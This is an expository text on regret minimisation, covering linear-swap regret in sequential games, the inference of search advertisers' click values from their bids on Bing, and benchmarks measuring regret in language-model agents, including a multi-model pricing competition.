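A correlated equilibrium can use many points and needs only a "fixed set", in which every point is a weighted average of values that f takes on the set. Anagnostides and colleagues proved that finding a fixed set of polynomial size is as hard as finding a fixed point if the permitted error is small enough, even though a fixed set seems easier to find. They derived a similar result for games with simpler payoffs by assuming the PCP-for-PPAD conjecture, which OpenAI recently announced a proof of. The question is still open for game trees like poker's.

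### Linear changes and beyond

In a game with many steps, we can write a strategy as a list of numbers, one for each sequence of the player's own actions. Each number is the probability that the player chooses every action in that sequence. A linear change replaces each number with a weighted sum of the old ones. Farina and Pipis (2023), in *Polynomial-Time Linear-Swap Regret Minimization in Imperfect-Information Sequential Games*, gave the first efficient learner with no regret against all linear changes in such games. In a one-step game, every swap is linear, so this standard is the same as swap regret.

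Linear changes to play can use information that simpler changes miss. *Breaking the Square-Root Barrier for Linear Swap Regret in Polyhedral Games* (Pollatos and Marchesi, 2026) discusses a student, good or bad, who sends one of two signals to a professor. The professor accepts anyone who sends the signal that a mediator recommends to good students. A bad student who looks only at the recommendation for bad students gets in half the time, whether they follow it or do the opposite. A linear change lets the bad student send the signal recommended to good students instead, which raises the student's expected total payoff over 100 rounds from 350 to 500.

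Zhang, Anagnostides and colleagues (2025), in *Learning and Computation of Φ-Equilibria at the Frontier of Tractability*, found roughly where efficient learning ends. They measure a set of changes by its dimension k, the number of coefficients needed to specify one change. For strategies with 100 coordinates, k is 10,100 for linear changes, 515,100 for quadratic ones and about 17.7 million for cubic ones. Their learner brings regret per round below ε after a number of rounds that is polynomial in k and proportional to 1/ε². They also show that for some sets of dimension k, every learner needs at least √k/4 rounds once ε is small enough. Learning is therefore feasible for polynomial changes of any fixed degree, but it can take exponentially many rounds for sets whose dimension is exponential in the number of coordinates. The boundary is only rough because the two bounds involve different powers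 of k, and for quadratic changes the lower bound is just 179 rounds.

In step 2 of Gordon and colleagues' method, the learner may be unable to find a strategy that φ leaves unchanged if φ is nonlinear. Zhang and colleagues need only a random mixture of strategies that φ leaves the same on average. A simple way to get one is to start from any strategy, apply φ 99 times, and pick at random from the resulting sequence of 100 strategies, including the first. Applying φ to each strategy in the sequence turns it into the next one, so the average changes by only a hundredth of the difference between the first strategy and the new last one.

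Two papers from 2026 improved the bounds for linear changes. The earlier efficient method for general strategy sets with d coordinates had a regret bound of at least the order of d⁴√T. *Swap Regret Minimization Through Response-Based Approachability* (Anagnostides, Farina and colleagues, 2026) reduced this to the order of d√T and proved that no learner can do better in general when T is large. With 100 coordinates and a target average regret of 0.1, the number of rounds needed falls from 10¹⁸ to 10⁶, ignoring constants. However, the learner must transform the strategy set into a convenient shape before play begins, and this step may take too long.

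Pollatos and Marchesi studied players who all use the same learning method, so that nobody faces an adversary. Over T rounds, each player's regret against linear changes then grows like T^(1/3) in general, and only like log T in game trees. But the factor multiplying the logarithm is about 400 million for two players with 100 complete action sequences each, so the bound guarantees nothing until around ten billion rounds.

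### Is feasibility a standard of rationality?

Farina and Pipis write that the size of the set of changes "determines a natural notion of rationality", and they look for the strongest notion a learner can achieve efficiently. This is close to Simon's view that theorists shouldn't prescribe what no procedure can find. If guarding against every swap takes 10²⁷ rounds, a player shouldn't be faulted for failing to do it.

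But that excuses the player only from guaranteeing against all swaps at once. The woman who never upgraded the seats missed a gain that was easy to see and take, regardless of which set of changes theorists had found feasible. It would be odd to call her rational just because her learning method has a proven guarantee against some other kind of change.

Requiring that learning be feasible also doesn't determine a single set of changes. Farina and Pipis note that neither the set of linear changes nor the set that Morrill and colleagues study contains the other. What counts as efficient also depends on how we describe the game. If we wrote out poker as one table with a row for every plan, a learner could handle all swaps in time polynomial in the size of the table, but only because the table would be astronomically large. Research also expands the set of changes that we know learners can handle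 efficiently, but the algorithm Farina and Pipis published in 2023 didn't make anyone's play less rational.

Better reasons for choosing a set come from its benefits to the player. The benchmark games give some evidence that players earn more with larger sets, at least when they have time for slower updates. Another benefit is protection against exploitation. The 2026 method of Anagnostides and colleagues also keeps profile swap regret low, and earlier work had shown that having none is equivalent to being safe from manipulation by a strategic opponent. Theorists therefore already had a purpose for this standard when an efficient algorithm made it usable.

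Even considering every possible swap does not account for how opponents would react. If we treat each round as a separate game, the player who always defected against tit-for-tat had no swap regret either, although steady cooperation would have earned far more.

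## Judging real learners by regret: advertisers and language models

To calculate a learner's regret, we have to know its rewards, and with a real company we often don't. An advertiser on a search engine knows roughly how much it gains from each click on its ad, but the search engine sees only the advertiser's bids.

Economists usually infer such values by assuming that bidders are in equilibrium, so that each bid is the best response to the others. They then infer the value per click that would make the advertiser's bid the best one. Nekipelov, Syrgkanis and Tardos (2015), in *Econometrics for Learning Agents*, argued that search advertising changes too fast for the equilibrium assumption. Advertisers launch new campaigns every day, and the search engine keeps experimenting with its auctions. They assumed only that each advertiser has low regret against every fixed bid, whatever algorithm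 it uses. This assumption is weaker, because a bidder in equilibrium also has no regret against any fixed bid.

### Three bids and the values that fit them

In these auctions, an advertiser bids an amount per click. Higher bids tend to win better positions on the page, which attract more clicks. For each click, the advertiser pays only the lowest bid that would have kept its position. The search engine records every bid, so an analyst can calculate how many clicks a different bid would have brought and what they would have cost.

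Suppose that only three bids are possible, and that an advertiser bid $1 in half the hours of a week and $2 in the other half.

| | Clicks per hour | Cost per hour |
|---|---|---|
| Actual bids | 12 | $11 |
| Always $1 | 10 | $5 |
| Always $2 | 14 | $15 |
| Always $3 | 16 | $25 |

If a click is worth v dollars, the advertiser earned 12v − 11 per hour, and always bidding $1 would have earned 10v − 5. The difference is 6 − 2v. If the advertiser's regret is at most ε dollars per hour, three inequalities must therefore hold:

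- 6 − 2v ≤ ε (against always bidding $1)
- 2v − 4 ≤ ε (against always bidding $2)
- 4v − 14 ≤ ε (against always bidding $3)

The *rationalizable set* contains every pair of a value v and a regret ε that satisfies all of them. If we allow a regret of $2 per hour, a click may be worth anything from $2 to $3. As we lower the limit, the range shrinks, and at $1 only a value of $2.50 is left. The regret is at least $1 whatever a click is worth, so the assumption that no fixed bid would have earned more can't be right for this advertiser.

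In general, let ΔP(b) be the extra clicks that a fixed bid b would have brought, and ΔC(b) the extra cost. The condition is then

v · ΔP(b) ≤ ΔC(b) + ε, for every fixed bid b.

Nekipelov and colleagues show that as the sample of auctions grows, the error in the estimated set shrinks almost as fast as it does for methods that assume equilibrium.

### Nine accounts on Bing

Nekipelov and colleagues applied the method to a week of data from Microsoft's search engine, Bing. They chose nine advertisers' accounts, all from one industry, whose bids changed often, sometimes several times an hour, so these advertisers probably used software to bid. Each account has many listings, each with its own bid. The calculation assumes that a listing's value per click stayed the same all week.

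To compare listings, they expressed regret as a share of what the best fixed bid would have earned, and picked the value per click that made this share smallest. In the example, that value is again $2.50. At that value, the advertiser earned $19 per hour and the best fixed bid would have earned $20, so the regret is 5%.

The accounts all showed a similar pattern. Almost 30% of the listings had a regret of about zero or less. Regret is negative when an advertiser changes its bids at the right times and so beats every fixed bid. The other 70% had regrets spread fairly evenly between zero and 40%. Nekipelov and colleagues suggest that these listings were still in a learning phase, but we can't tell a slow learner from one that never improves with only a week of data.

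On average, advertisers bid about 60% of the inferred value. Bidding below value can be sensible, because a better position often makes every click more expensive. Advertisers tended to bid a slightly smaller share of the value on listings with more regret. For a few listings, bids were above the estimated value of a click, perhaps because that value had changed during the week. *Learning and Trust in Auction Markets* (2017) later estimated rationalizable sets for nine bidders in each of six markets.

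### When the analyst sees less

*The Economics of No-Regret Learning Algorithms* (Hartline, 2026) reviews what economists have done with this approach since. If the analyst can work out the result of every alternative bid, as in the example, the rationalizable set is exact. With partial feedback, the analyst sees only the results of the bids the advertiser made. The analyst can still estimate the set if the advertiser tries every bid often enough and the analyst knows the probability of each bid.

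The analyst divides each result by the probability of the bid that produced it. Suppose the advertiser bids $3 with probability 1/20 and gets 16 clicks whenever it does. The analyst counts each of those hours as 320 clicks and all other hours as zero, which gives the right average of 16. Rare bids make the estimate noisy. In Hartline's test of whether a seller's regret is below a chosen limit, halving the lowest probability of any price quadruples the number of rounds in the test's guarantee.

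An analyst could also assume low swap regret, which leaves fewer possible values. Suppose the advertiser in the example bid $2 in the hours when clicks were expensive and $1 when they were cheap. In the expensive hours, bidding $1 would have brought four fewer clicks and saved $12. In the cheap hours, bidding $2 would have brought four more clicks and cost $8 more. At $2.50 per click, either swap gains $2 per hour, so the swap regret is $2, while the external regret is $1.

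No other value makes the swap regret lower than $2. If we assume that external regret is at most $1.50, the value could be anywhere from $2.25 to $2.75. If we instead assume that swap regret is at most $1.50, no value fits, so this advertiser doesn't bid as well as we assumed.

### Reasons for a small regret

A small measured regret may be due more to the method than to the advertiser, because the method picks the click value that makes the advertiser look best. If a click in the example were really worth $4, the advertiser's regret would be $4 per hour, but the estimate would still be $1.

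Predictions provide a more independent test. Hartline reports that Nisan and Noti (2017) used a related method on data from experiments with human subjects, and that it predicted better than classical models. Noti and Syrgkanis (2021) found that their version also predicted better than classical methods how bidders in online ad auctions would behave when conditions changed, such as the supply of ads. These results support describing bidders as having low regret, though they don't show that the bidders were skilful.

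In some tasks, skill makes no difference. Over a long series of fair coin flips, every way of guessing has the same low expected regret per flip. In other tasks, a learner can have low average regret and still occasionally do very badly. Suppose a gambler settles on a slot machine after a few plays. In nine runs out of ten, it is the best machine and the gambler has no regret, but in the tenth the gambler's regret is 40 points. The average regret is 4 points, which is less than the 5 points a careful gambler loses in every run by trying the other machines.

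*When Greedy Wins* (2025) found a similar problem in language models trained on slot-machine tasks. Models trained to imitate a standard algorithm called UCB, which favours machines it has seldom tried, had average regret as low as UCB's or lower. But on problems unlike those in training, their results varied more and their worst cases were worse.

The comparison class may also be too weak. If clicks are worth more in the evening, an advertiser can have no regret against any fixed bid and still miss an easy gain from bidding more then.

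Fixed bids are a particularly poor benchmark when rivals react, because the regret calculation leaves the rivals' bids unchanged. Suppose a click is worth $4, but the advertiser always bids $1 because a higher bid would start a bidding war. According to the table, always bidding $2 would have brought four more clicks for an extra $10. The advertiser therefore appears to have no regret if a click is worth $2.50 or less, and an analyst who looks for the lowest regret would wrongly conclude that the value is in that range.

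Hartline discusses a similar problem with a proposed test for collusion between pricing algorithms. A regulator would check whether each seller has low swap regret. If the regulator doesn't know a seller's costs, it uses the costs that make the regret lowest. In a simulation, sellers with high prices could pass this test, because their prices would have been competitive if their costs had been higher.

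### Language models

Researchers who test language models can set the rewards themselves, so they don't have to infer them. In *Do LLM Agents Have Regret?*, Park, Liu and colleagues (2024) told GPT-4 and several other models how every action had done so far and asked for the probability of choosing each action next. The prompts didn't mention regret. The comparison class contained the fixed actions, usually two.

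Park and colleagues estimated how fast regret grew over T rounds by fitting a curve proportional to T^β. A β below 1 suggests that regret per round is falling, although no finite test can show that it will reach zero. In their longest tests, of 500 rounds, the prompt gave only each action's total loss. When the losses were random, β was about 0.85 for GPT-4o and between 0.52 and 0.68 for two standard no-regret algorithms. Playing ten times as many rounds reduces regret per round by 29% if β is 0.85, compared with 60% if β is 0.6.

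The models also played repeated games with up to four players. Their regret mostly grew more slowly than the number of rounds and was often lower than that of the standard algorithms.

The language models did worse on sequences designed to mislead them. When the better of two actions alternated exactly, GPT-4 detected the pattern and had low regret. When the losses also contained some noise, Park and colleagues could no longer rule out that its regret grew in proportion to the number of rounds. They also couldn't rule this out when an adversary always gave the higher loss to the action the model favoured. The weighted-experts algorithm has no regret in either case.

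*Continuous Latent Contexts Enable Efficient Online Learning in Transformers* (2026) tested DeepSeek-V3 with four experts over 100 rounds and included for comparison a rule that uses only the previous round. This comparison is useful because a model that does no better than the rule may not be learning from earlier rounds.

Regret can also guide training. Park, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Post-Training LLMs as Better Decision-Making Agents*, let a model attempt each task several times, trained it on the lowest-regret attempts, including their written reasoning, and repeated the process. This improved the decisions of several small models and GPT-4o mini, and the improvement carried over to tasks with different lengths and numbers of actions. An attempt can have low regret through luck as well as skill, so results on new tasks are better evidence than results on the training tasks. *Training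 with (Swap) Regret Loss in a Single-Layer Self-Attention Model* (2026) proposes a way to train models directly for low swap regret.

More recent models have faced a harder test, against rivals that react. In *Can LLM Agents Price Competitively?*, Ahmed, Cai and colleagues (2026) had 11 models compete against three simple bots to sell to 24 simulated customers over about 79 rounds. In each round, the model chose one of 125 versions of a product and a price for each customer, without knowing what the customer wanted. Half the customers changed their preferences partway through, without warning.

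For each customer and round, the benchmark was the most profitable offer that would have beaten the bots' actual offers. The table shows average results for two of the best performers and for GPT-5.4 with and without extended reasoning.

| Model | Profit | Best possible in hindsight | Share achieved | Regret from lost sales | Regret from low prices |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6, highest effort | $2,976 | $9,282 | 32% | $2,678 | $3,628 |
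| Gemini 3.1 Pro | $2,614 | $8,443 | 31% | $1,565 | $4,264 |
| GPT-5.4, high effort | $1,936 | $8,564 | 23% | $1,570 | $5,058 |
| GPT-5.4, no reasoning | $266 | $11,023 | 2% | $7,703 | $3,054 |

Extended reasoning raised GPT-5.4's profit sevenfold. It won far more sales, but it also lost more by charging too little.

A share of 32% is better than it sounds, because the benchmark allows a different offer in every round, which makes it nearly as demanding as the class of all weather schedules. Comparing the models with other learners is a better measure of skill. Thompson sampling, run separately for each customer, earned $1,426 and outearned six of the 11 models at their basic settings.

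The benchmark also depends on how the model played. The bots raised their prices to a customer after winning a sale and lowered them after losing one. GPT-5.4 without reasoning lost so many sales that its rivals raised their prices, which made the best possible profit higher for it than for the other models. Ahmed and colleagues therefore recalculated the results with the same typical level of competition for every model. Among the top seven, only Opus 4.6 and Gemini 3.1 Pro changed rank, swapping first and second place. This still isn't policy regret, because the calculation doesn't replay the market from the start.
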